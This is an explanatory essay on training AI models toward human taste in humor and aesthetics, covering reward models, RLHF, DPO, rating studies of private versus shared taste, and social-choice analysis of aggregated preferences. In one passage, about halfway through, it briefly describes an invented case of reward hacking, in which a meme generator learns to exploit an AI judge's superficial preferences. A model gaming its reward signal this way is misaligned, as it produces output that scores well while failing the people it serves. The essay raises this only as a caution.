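# Training AI on Human Taste When Tastes Differ and Change

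## What it means to train a model toward taste

Developers train AI models on human judgments by showing people two outputs, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more of what people chose. Training a model toward taste means using this method for qualities such as humor, beauty and good prose, where human judgments are the only standard because no answer key exists. This is difficult because people disagree about what is good, and what they like can change once they have seen a lot of it.

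A cartoon caption contest illustrates the first difficulty. The magazine *The New Yorker* invites readers to write captions for a cartoon, and researchers have turned the contest results into a test of which of two captions is funnier. *Anamnesis* (2026), a paper on simulating survey respondents, reproduces one such pair. Caption A reads "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center." Caption B reads "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." The dataset lists B as the winner. A reader who laughs only at A has not misunderstood anything, but the dataset records only one winner, so it omits that reader's preference.

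### From a choice to a score

Such a record, called a preference pair, consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a note of which one a person preferred. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that the preferred output only has to be better than the alternative. Two weak captions can therefore make a usable pair.

Pairs by themselves give no way to judge a caption that nobody has compared with anything. For that, developers need scores, and the standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred:

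P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two captions. Equal scores give each caption a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring caption a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every caption changes no prediction, and a score of 4 has meaning only relative to another score.

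The scores come from a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to give any output a single score. Developers usually make one by adding a small scoring layer to a language model and training the result on the preference pairs. For each pair, the training penalty is −log P(winner preferred to loser), which shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score captions that no person has rated.

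When the two readers disagree, the captions' scores depend on whose vote is in the training data. If the data contain only the vote for B, the penalty keeps shrinking as B's score rises above A's, and nothing in that pair limits the gap. If the data contain both votes, they push the scores in opposite directions, and the total penalty is lowest when the scores are equal. But two captions would also get equal scores if every reader picked at random, so the scores don't show whether each caption delights some readers or neither interests anyone.

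The same thing happens with larger groups. If 60 of 100 readers choose B, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. That gap fits equally well whether every reader leans slightly toward B or 60 readers always prefer B and 40 always prefer A.

### From a score to a trained model

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The model writes a caption, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward whatever scored well. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, though, and a model that chases its scores hard enough will find outputs that score well and please nobody. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

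average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement.

Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either caption in the sixty–forty pair. With β at 1, the trained model writes B one and a half times as often as A, which matches the readers' split. With β at 0.1, it writes B about 58 times as often, so the caption that forty readers in a hundred preferred nearly disappears. The optimization causes this even though the labels are correct and the reward model accurately reflects the readers' split.

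Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each winner relative to its loser, measured against the starting model. DPO still relies on a single score. Lambert stresses that it fits a reward, which is implicit in how far the model's probabilities have moved, and its derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry formula.

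Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. A developer generates N outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the model that generated them. Any flaws in the scores carry over directly into the selection.

### Where an answer key exists

Mathematics and programming need much less of this machinery. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the model's answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Most such setups use no reward model, and many developers have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned score. Lambert then prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which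 is better, a question that no such check can answer.

In the AI Engineer talk *Ending AI Slop* (2026), Thais Castello Branco argued that people wrongly credit models for being good at code, when the reason is that code can be split into parts, run and checked. Castello Branco, the founder of Taste Labs, a startup that collects expert judgments for AI training, also thinks some of design can be made checkable. There is no test for "make a great page," but a program can check whether a page follows a company's brand rules for colors, typefaces and spacing. People still have to judge whether an odd layout works.

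Most creative work seems to involve both qualities a program can check and qualities that are a matter of taste. A program can count the syllables in a haiku, but developers fall back on preference pairs to teach a model what makes one haiku better than another.

### Two assumptions that taste breaks

The first assumption is that one score fits everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice as pooling people's judgments, fitting one reward model to them, and optimizing against its score. Pooling makes sense when everyone is aiming at the same answer, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the two caption readers are aiming at different ones. Collecting ten times as many labels would measure the disagreement between people like them more precisely without resolving it, and a compromise might please neither side. The obvious remedy is a personalized reward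 model, which gives different scores for different people, but developers must then record who gave each label and learn enough about each person to predict their other judgments.

The second assumption is that an output's score stays accurate after people have seen the output. This is harmless in the control problems around which reinforcement learning developed. In one of Lambert's teaching examples, a thermostat earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 70 degrees is worth as much on the thousandth day as on the first. But jokes get less funny with repetition. Labelers compare outputs before the trained model reaches the public, so a reward model captures the taste of people who have not yet seen that model repeat the same joke in many variations.

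Lambert notes that human preferences drift constantly with experience. Preference drift here means any change over time in what a person or population prefers, whatever its cause. Drift is harder to deal with when the model causes it. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the companies train their models further on which pictures users pick. If earlier pictures have shaped what those users now like or are tired of, their picks carry that influence into the next version of the model, creating a feedback loop.

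### Carelessness, disagreement and change

Suppose a dataset contains both "A beat B" and "B beat A". This contradiction could have at least three causes, and a developer should respond to each differently. Engineers tend to call such contradictions label noise, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise.

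A labeler may have been careless, since people get tired and click without reading. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of how people labeled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, checked for this "autopilot" partly by looking for long runs of the same label. Careless labels contain no information about taste, so they can be discarded without losing any.

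Two labelers can also sincerely disagree. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed calling this "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold. Castello Branco's rule for design data is to look for a mistake when two experts disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text below it, but to keep both answers when they disagree about style. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models a narrower kind of disagreement, in which labelers agree on which response is better but differ over how bad the other one is. It does not cover our two caption readers, who disagree about which caption is better.

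The third possibility is that one labeler has changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists annotator drift separately from noise and ambiguity, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. This is sound advice if the labeler's standards have slipped, but bad advice if the labeler has grown tired of a type of joke that everyone else is growing tired of too, because calibration would then remove the evidence of changing taste that the developer needs.

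Chew and colleagues give a formula for pulling some of this apart. They start from a true label for each item and split the error in an observed label into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The first term is the difficulty of item j (this β is unrelated to the one in RLHF). The second, ρ_i, is the stable tendency of person i, and the third, σ_ijt, is whatever varies when the same person labels the same item on occasion t. An extended version of the model covers tasks where each person has their own truth. This version suits humor because it treats ρ_i as the person's taste rather than as error. The formula has no separate term for change, so a real shift in someone's taste would be counted in σ_ijt along with fatigue and distraction.

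Separating the parts requires repeated ratings of the same thing by the same person, and most preference datasets have few or none. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting them. They doubt RLHF's assumptions that each labeler has a preference and that the task captures it. Some labelers have no opinion and answer only because someone asked. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and sometimes the rating task itself produces the answer. The proposed tests include showing the same item again later, rewording it, and swapping the order of the options. An answer that stays the same throughout probably reflects a real preference. But these tests don't detect when two consistent raters mean different things by the same word, as when "funny" means clever to one reader and laugh-out-loud to another.

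Jokes are also hard to retest because the first reading changes the experience of the second. A reader who laughs at a joke on Monday but not on Friday may have clicked carelessly, never had much of an opinion, or remembered the punchline. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers have to compare people who saw the material between the two readings with people who did not.

### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

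These worries matter more widely now that companies train models on more than mathematics. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste* (2026) calls taste one of the next frontiers in model development and says the leading laboratories are working out how to move into writing and design. Anthropic launched Claude Design in April, and the magazine says its particular look is already spreading across the internet. Surge, which helps laboratories refine their models, works with poets and other published writers. The magazine imagines the job as reading two AI-generated poems, rating and commenting on them, and moving on to the next two. Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers, now connects its members with AI developers who want feedback, and its chief executive says people at the top of their fields earn roughly $50 to $250 an hour.

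Taste Labs came out of stealth with $18.5 million in funding. According to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure*, the company wants to teach models first to recognize poor work and then to adapt to individual tastes. That order makes sense if people agree more about what is bad than about what is good, which rating studies can test.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), which built tests from the *New Yorker* caption contest, suggested feeding caption rankings into an RLHF loop to produce funnier captions. anruigu (2026), a researcher who works on refining models after their initial training, described how a meme generator could go wrong if it learned from an AI judge that was learning alongside it. The judge would come to reward superficial features that the generator can easily produce, such as absurdity and random combinations of words, and the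 generator would end up making memes that the judge rates highly but people don't find funny. The example is invented, but the worry is reasonable, and it is one argument for keeping people in the process. That again raises the question of which people to choose. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company that the result depends on the taste of the experts and of the staff who choose and direct them.

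### What each kind of evidence can show

Rating studies measure how much people agree about the same pictures or jokes, and repeated ratings can separate stable taste from inconsistency. These studies involve no training, so they do not show what a model would learn from people who disagree. Researchers can prove mathematically what a training method will learn from people who differ in a specified way, but the result applies to real people only if they differ in that way.

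Training experiments come closer to practice. Researchers train a model on human choices, then have people or other models judge its output. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judging, since one round of ratings from one group is weak evidence that a model is funny. An exposure experiment, which randomly assigns people to see something more or less often, is the best way to find out whether seeing more of it changes how much they like it. Random assignment makes it clear whether exposure caused the change, but a laboratory session does not closely resemble months of ordinary use.

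Simulations can run a feedback loop for any number of rounds, but researchers must specify in advance how the simulated people change, and much of the result depends on that choice. Field data from deployed systems come from real people and can cover years, but the product, its users and the wider culture all change at the same time, so it is often hard to tell which of them caused a given result.

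## Rating studies of how far people agree on beauty and humor

Preference datasets rarely contain the repeated ratings needed to tell stable taste from carelessness, but psychologists have collected some for art and faces. For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues recruited 95 women in Vienna, most of them psychology students. The women rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, from 1 to 7, and rated them all again a week later. The researchers told about half of the women to follow their own taste and the rest to guess what other people would like.

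### Separating shared taste, private taste and error

The analysis treats each rating as a sum of parts, leaving aside some very small differences between the two sessions:

rating = overall average + appeal of the picture + leniency of the person + that person's particular liking for that picture + error

A rating depends partly on an artwork's appeal to people in general and partly on the rater's leniency, because a lenient person scores everything high. If a woman rates an artwork two points higher than its appeal and her leniency would predict, and does so again a week later, those two points reflect her particular liking for it. Any difference that doesn't repeat counts as error.

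The researchers then estimated how much each part varies. Among the women who followed their own taste, the variances were:

| Part of the rating | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal of the picture (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Particular liking (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Leniency of the person | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |

The beholder index, which the psychologist Hönekopp introduced in 2006, expresses private taste as a fraction of all stable taste:

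beholder index = private / (private + shared)

Private taste made up 74% of these women's stable taste in abstract art (1.342 / [1.342 + 0.460]) and 36% of their stable taste in faces.

Another version of the index counts leniency as private taste, which raises the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. It's hard to say which version is right in general, because a rater who scores everything high may enjoy everything or may just use the scale differently. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves leniency out of private taste because of this ambiguity. The version without leniency is the relevant one for preference pairs, where only the difference between two scores matters.

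Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error for the index because they knew of no adequate way to calculate them. But the gap between art and faces is large, and their result for faces is close to the 0.37 that Hönekopp found for women judging men.

### How well one score can serve one person

A consensus score that measured every artwork's appeal without error would explain 0.460 / (0.460 + 1.342), or about 26%, of the variance in one woman's stable taste. The correlation between the score and her taste would be the square root of that share, about 0.5. For faces, the same calculation gives about 64% and a correlation of 0.8.

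These are upper limits, and hiring more labelers can't raise them. If shared appeal and individual taste both follow a bell curve, then in about 67% of pairs the perfect score would pick the artwork a given woman prefers, compared with 50% for a coin flip. For pairs of faces, it would be right about 79% of the time. A personalized reward model could in principle do better, because private taste is stable enough to learn.

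Asking labelers to set their own taste aside might bring them closer to the consensus, and the women who guessed what others would like provide a test of this. For faces, the instruction seems to have worked a little, since the shared part grew and the index fell from 0.36 to 0.27. For artworks, the index fell from 0.74 to 0.68, but the shared part didn't grow, and error rose from about 23% of the total variance to 31%. It seems that the women had little idea what other people like in abstract art, so the instruction mostly made their answers less consistent.

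### Why a reliable average can hide disagreement

Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, had 757 people in the United States rate the beauty of photographs online. Each person rated 225 photographs from a set of 900 showing animals, objects, people and scenes. To check reliability, the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, averaged the ratings within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation averaged 0.976 over 1,000 splits. But the correlation between two individuals' ratings averaged only about 0.40.

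Both numbers are right. Averaging over many people cancels out private taste along with error, so the averages can be extremely steady even when individuals differ a lot. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k people is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the Vienna study, any two women's ratings of the artworks typically correlated at only about 0.2, yet the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same reliability for 48 raters whose ratings correlate at 0.19.

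Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, asked students in York how much the people in a set of photographs looked like the student's own mother or father, a question on which people have no reason to agree. The average correlation between students was 0.08, but ten raters were enough to produce a reliability of 0.48. The researchers point out that 80 raters with a correlation of 0.10 would reach 0.90. A developer therefore can't conclude that people agree because a dataset of taste judgments has a reliability of 0.9.

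Percentages for shared taste can also mislead because they depend on how they are calculated. Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19% of the variance in their beauty ratings to shared taste and 58% to personal taste, which makes taste in photographs look about as personal as taste in abstract art. But they got these figures by squaring correlations, and in the model behind the beholder index, the correlation between two people is already the shared fraction of the variance. Dividing that correlation by the correlation between a person's own earlier and later ratings gives the shared part of stable taste. For the Vienna artworks, this is roughly 0.20 / 0.71, or 28%, close to the 26% calculated from the variances. For the photographs, it is about 0.40 / 0.88, or 45%, which puts them between faces and abstract art. When Kramer and colleagues applied both methods to attractiveness ratings of unfamiliar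 faces, squaring gave a shared part of 37% and the index gave 69%.

The photograph ratings are some evidence against the idea that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. If they did, that would be a reason to teach models to recognize poor work first. Raters agreed more about photographs at both ends of the scale than about those in the middle, but most of this is an artifact, because a photograph can average near 1 or 7 only if most raters give it similar scores. Brielmann and Pelli simulated that effect, and the agreement it didn't explain was mainly about the most beautiful photographs, not the ugliest. This may not hold for clumsy design or bad prose, which people may judge differently from ugly photographs.

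### How the choice of pictures and people changes the result

The shared part of taste varies widely with what people are judging. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, reports an analysis by Vessel and colleagues that put the shared part at 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 11% to 12% for architecture and 8% for artworks. For artworks, even a score that perfectly captured the consensus would correlate with one person's taste at less than 0.3.

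The beholder index also varies with how similar the pictures are. People agree more easily about a set that runs from ugly to gorgeous, whereas their ratings of similar pictures mostly reflect private taste. Kramer and colleagues found an index of 0.31 for the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, against 0.49 in one of Hönekopp's experiments. They suspect the difference arose because their faces covered a wider range of ages, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) chose three fairly similar abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Winter. Their index for liking was 0.86, and 0.85 when they repeated the study with new participants.

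I would expect the same thing to happen during training.

As a model improves, its outputs become more alike in quality. People are more likely to disagree about captions once the obviously bad ones are gone, so a consensus score is probably a worse guide late in training than at the start.

Specker and colleagues had 100 students rate each work on 14 scales. The students mostly agreed about whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad. The exact figures are uncertain (the index for happy–sad fell from 0.41 to 0.21 in the replication), but ratings on these three scales were mainly shared both times, while ratings of liking and interest were almost entirely private. It may therefore be easier to train a model to make pictures that most people find warm than pictures that most people like.

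Half of those students were studying art history, and they did not consistently agree with one another more than the psychology students did. So hiring people who know more about art won't necessarily produce a consensus. But students are not professional critics, and fiction may be different because expert and lay readers diverge there. Gender doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In Brielmann and Pelli's data, men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94, and the main exception was a group of pictures of nude couples, which women rated higher than men did.

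Most of the raters in the Vienna and York studies were young, Western and female. Specker and colleagues argue that if such a uniform group disagrees, a more varied one is unlikely to agree more. That seems right, but the taste these raters shared may partly be the taste of one culture, and a consensus score for the whole world could do worse.

### Agreement about what is funny

Evidence on humor is thinner, and few studies have people rate the same jokes twice. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained language models to write jokes. They showed three evaluators 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines and asked which joke in each pair was funnier. All three picked the same joke in 19 pairs (31.7%). If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 15 pairs (25%), so chance alone could easily explain the result.

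The three evaluators were also more alike than most audiences. All were master's students in computer science or AI, and the researchers picked them from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another on a trial set. But most pairs compared two reasonably capable models, which makes agreement harder. Ajayi and Mitra also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.412, with an AI judge counted as an additional rater, but this doesn't fit their percentages. All three evaluators agreed on 31.7% of pairs, which means that any two agreed about 54% of the time on average, barely better than chance. For comparison, the bell-curve calculation suggests that two of the Vienna women would agree on about 56% of pairs of abstract artworks.

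Researchers who need a reliable measure of funniness usually add raters. In *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations*, eight people scored how funny participants' ideas were, and the researchers used that many because people differ so much in what amuses them. The ratings had a reliability of 0.73. If that figure describes the average of all eight raters, as such figures often do, two raters' scores would correlate at only about 0.25.

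*Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023) tested whether the groups people belong to predict what they find funny. In the study, 5,473 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States filled in questionnaires on demographics, personality, mood and attitudes, then each rated ten jokes and humorous images. The researchers trained a prediction model on most of the ratings and tested it on the rest. Individual demographic and psychological variables barely improved its accuracy. The same person's ratings of other jokes helped more, as did very specific facts about the person and the joke, such as whether someone shown a *Game of Thrones* meme knew the series.

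This suggests that a separate reward model for each age group or gender would capture little of people's private taste in humor. But a person's earlier ratings also show how lenient they are, which helps predict their scores but not which of two jokes they will choose. Mood may work similarly. In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, a small study, people in a better mood beforehand gave higher funniness ratings on average, while personality traits and intelligence did not predict the ratings.

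These studies provide little evidence about cultural differences. Rosenbusch and Visser's participants came from three Western countries, and all of them rated jokes in English. Other humor datasets include even less information about their raters. *What's in a pun?* uses ratings from people whom the original researchers required only to be in the United States and to call themselves native English speakers. A model trained on such data would learn an average sense of humor, but no one would know which groups of people that average represented.

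### Whether people agree with themselves

In the Vienna study, a woman's ratings in the two sessions correlated at 0.71 for artworks and 0.80 for faces. Two different women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only 0.2, which shows that private taste is real. But each woman's ratings were still inconsistent enough that, if ratings follow a bell curve, a woman who chose between two random artworks would reverse her choice a week later about a quarter of the time.

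Some of that inconsistency could be real change in taste, which a study with only two sessions can't separate from error. Comparing studies with different gaps between ratings helps. Kramer and colleagues had students rate faces twice in one sitting and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of attractiveness ratings, about the same as the Vienna figure after a week. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different faces, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency appears within a single sitting and that a week adds little.

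In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked 76 people, from small children to the very old, to rank sets of eight portraits or landscapes from least to most favorite, and to rank them again two weeks later. Shuffling the pictures at random would move each one by about 2.6 places on average. Undergraduates, the most consistent group, moved them by about 1.1 places, older people by 1.7, and children aged three to six by 2.1. The groups were small, and the older people lived in Vienna while the others lived in New York State, so age may not be the whole explanation. If it is, a developer who kept only the most consistent labelers would underweight the tastes of older people.

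Pugach and colleagues cite studies in which people with dementia were about as consistent in their picture preferences as healthy people of the same age, despite much worse memory for the pictures. So people's consistency about pictures is unlikely to come from remembering their earlier answers, though their consistency about jokes may.

People's overall liking for a set of items can change while the order of the average ratings stays largely the same. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated paintings before and after making a series of choices between them. Average ratings correlated at 0.92 across the two rounds, but overall liking went up, possibly because the paintings had become familiar. Preference pairs drawn only from those paintings would not show this kind of change.

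Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that every label reflects a preference, looked for inconsistent ratings in data collected for AI training. In one dataset they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. They separated the two largely by asking whether the content gave anyone something to care about, so the split partly reflects their own judgment. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common either problem is.

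A painting or a joke usually gives people more to react to than a greeting does, so with taste the bigger risk is probably that people form their preferences on the spot. A reader comparing two captions may notice the wordplay one day and the cruelty another.

### What carries over from moral judgments

The most detailed recent study of changing answers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), is about moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. People changed their answers more often when a case involved more trade-offs or when they found the choice between the two patients close.

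That last finding should carry over to taste, because the Bradley–Terry model also predicts the most reversals when two options have nearly equal scores. Simple AI models also predicted inconsistent people less well, and their predictions for the least consistent group usually got worse as time passed after training. This result probably carries over too, and it suggests some real change on top of the noise. The 6% to 20% range doesn't carry over, because it depends on the cases the researchers chose.

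Kidney allocation and humor differ most in what a developer should do when people's preferences change. Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow people when they rethink their values and to ignore changes caused by tiredness, but they admit that choices alone often can't show which has happened. Some people in their study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean either fatigue or a more settled view. For kidney allocation, there is a good case for waiting for a person's considered judgment. But someone who is tired of a joke format needs no better reason to want a different one, and a model that kept following their earlier preference would get their taste wrong.

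## Theory of what one reward learns from people who disagree

Even a perfect consensus score would explain only about a quarter of one woman's stable taste in the Vienna artworks. A single reward fitted to people whose tastes differ still produces a ranking, and voting theory can describe what that ranking measures. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a mixed group of raters ranks outputs by their Borda scores, where an output's score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

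### How the fitted reward ranks three captions

Suppose a cartoon has three captions: a dark joke (D), a silly one (S) and an awkward pun (A). Of the people comparing them, 55% rank D first, then S, then A. The other 45% rank S first, then A, then D. So D beats both S and A by 55% to 45%, and everyone prefers S to A.

Adding up each caption's share of the votes against its two rivals gives:

- S: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45
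- D: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- A: 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45

Dividing these sums by two gives Borda scores of 0.725, 0.55 and 0.225. S gets the highest reward, even though 55% of people prefer D to S.

This happens because of what the fit has to match. Training adjusts a caption's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all the alternatives, equals its actual one:

Borda score of y = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

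The right-hand side rises with r_y, so a caption with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Only the averages have to match, so the predictions for single pairs can be badly wrong. Solving the equation for the three captions gives scores of about 0.53 for S, 0 for D and −0.99 for A, which lead to these predictions:

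| Pair | People who prefer the first caption | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| D against S | 55% | 37% |
| D against A | 55% | 73% |
| S against A | 100% | 82% |

S is still a defensible winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank D last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is equivalent to its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. The classic complaint is that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others can't stand, which is a serious problem if the product is supposed to be funny.

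The rule also rewards lying. If the 55% who like D pretended to rank A above S, the sums would become 1.10 for D, 1.00 for A and 0.90 for S, and D would win. Paid labelers may have little reason to do this, but users who know their clicks train the next model might.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two outputs, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each output. Real reward models break the last assumption because they score every output with the same parameters, which also lets them score captions that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every rater chose. This can happen because the fit gives most weight to differences that matter across many comparisons, and the two responses may differ in some other way. So the Borda result describes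 what a very flexible reward model would learn from a lot of data, and a real one may do worse.

### How the pool of captions changes the winner

Without A, D gets the higher reward because it beats S by 0.55 to 0.45. Nobody has changed their mind about either caption. S led before because of its comparisons with A.

The ranking of S and D also depends on how often A appears. Suppose the alternatives come from a model that sometimes writes awkward puns like A, and count a comparison between two captions of the same type as a tie. S ranks above D when such puns make up more than 10% of the pool. A developer who switched to a caption generator that writes fewer bad puns could therefore reverse the ranking of S and D without collecting any new opinions about them.

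Language models make this worse because they often write the same joke many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in the pool reflects how someone sampled and filtered the outputs as much as what people like. They describe giving each response less weight when the pool contains many similar ones, so that ten paraphrases count roughly as one. This requires a measure of how similar two responses are, which is hard to define for jokes because changing one word can ruin a punchline while leaving the text nearly identical.

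Even routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Training then ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win, according to Halpern and colleagues, and D comes first again. A developer who does this to remove noise has also decided that D should beat S. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for combining preferences.

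### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can satisfy four reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. First, the group ranking must contain no cycles. Second, if everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. Third, the group's order of X and Y must depend only on how people order those two. Fourth, no one person's ranking may always decide the result. Borda's rule breaks the third condition, as removing A showed. Majority vote on each pair satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle in which D beats S, S beats A and A beats D.

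Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue against a single reward, but concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. The theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilities. Gârbacea's weaker conclusion, that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values, seems right.

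The theorem shows only that every rule runs into trouble with some set of rankings, which doesn't mean that one reward must serve people badly. An and Du note that such results typically ignore how real data are distributed. If the problematic rankings are rare among people who compare captions, a flawed rule could work well nearly all the time. The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the order of people's preferences, so it doesn't settle what a developer could do with information about how strong those preferences are.

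### Why strong preferences count for little

Comparisons contain very little of that information. An even split gives captions D and S equal scores, even if half the readers love D and hate S and the other half feel the reverse. Either choice would then annoy half the readers, but the tied scores would look harmless to a developer.

Uneven splits cause a different problem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two groups. Put in terms of captions, 70% of readers prefer caption X to caption Y by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 30% prefer Y by, say, ten points. The first group chooses X about 73% of the time, and the second almost never does, so X gets 51% of the votes and the higher reward. But readers on average prefer Y by 2.3 points (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1). X would still get the higher reward if the second group preferred Y by a hundred points.

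Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are a weighted sum of an output's features, and under an assumption about how those features are distributed, the standard fit averages people's preferences with unequal weights. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first output of a pair. A person who is torn on a pair has p(1 − p) = 0.25, while one who is 99% sure has about 0.01, so the fit gives less weight to people with stronger preferences. As preferences grow stronger, the weight shrinks at the same rate as the preference it multiplies grows. Under their assumptions, a person's influence therefore levels off at a maximum that is in effect the same for everyone. Aouad and colleagues overstate this result when they write that, in the limit, the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences altogether.

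The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the training loss so that the target depends on which output wins each pair, regardless of the size of the majority. If people's liking for each output spreads symmetrically around its average, the majority chooses the output with the higher average liking, and the method recovers the right order. In simulations with AI personas modeled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. Without symmetry, however, the method can get the order wrong. It would still choose X in the 70–30 example, because X still has 51% of the votes.

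No other method can solve the problem completely with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons from an anonymous mixed group do not always reveal which output people like most on average. They also found that standard training does get the order right when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every output. This condition may roughly hold for captions that differ mainly in how well they are written, but it does not hold when some jokes divide people and others don't.

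### How optimization magnifies a small majority

Training a policy on the learned reward can nearly eliminate the less popular caption, as in the earlier sixty–forty example. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to the starting probabilities times exp(r / β), so a small β can have this effect even with a smaller majority.

A 55–45 preference corresponds to a score gap of log(55/45), or about 0.2. Dividing that gap by a β of 0.05 gives about 4, and exp(4) is about 55. If the starting model wrote the two captions equally often, the trained model would write the favored one about 55 times as often as the other, or 98% of the time.

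In general, the trained model's odds of preferring one answer to another are the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 preference becomes about a million to one. At 0.01, a 51–49 majority produces roughly the same 55-to-one ratio as in the example above.

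The effect makes errors in the ranking worse. In the three-caption example, S led D by 0.53 points. If β is 0.05 and the model starts out equally likely to write either caption, the trained model would write S about 40,000 times as often as D, even though most people prefer D.

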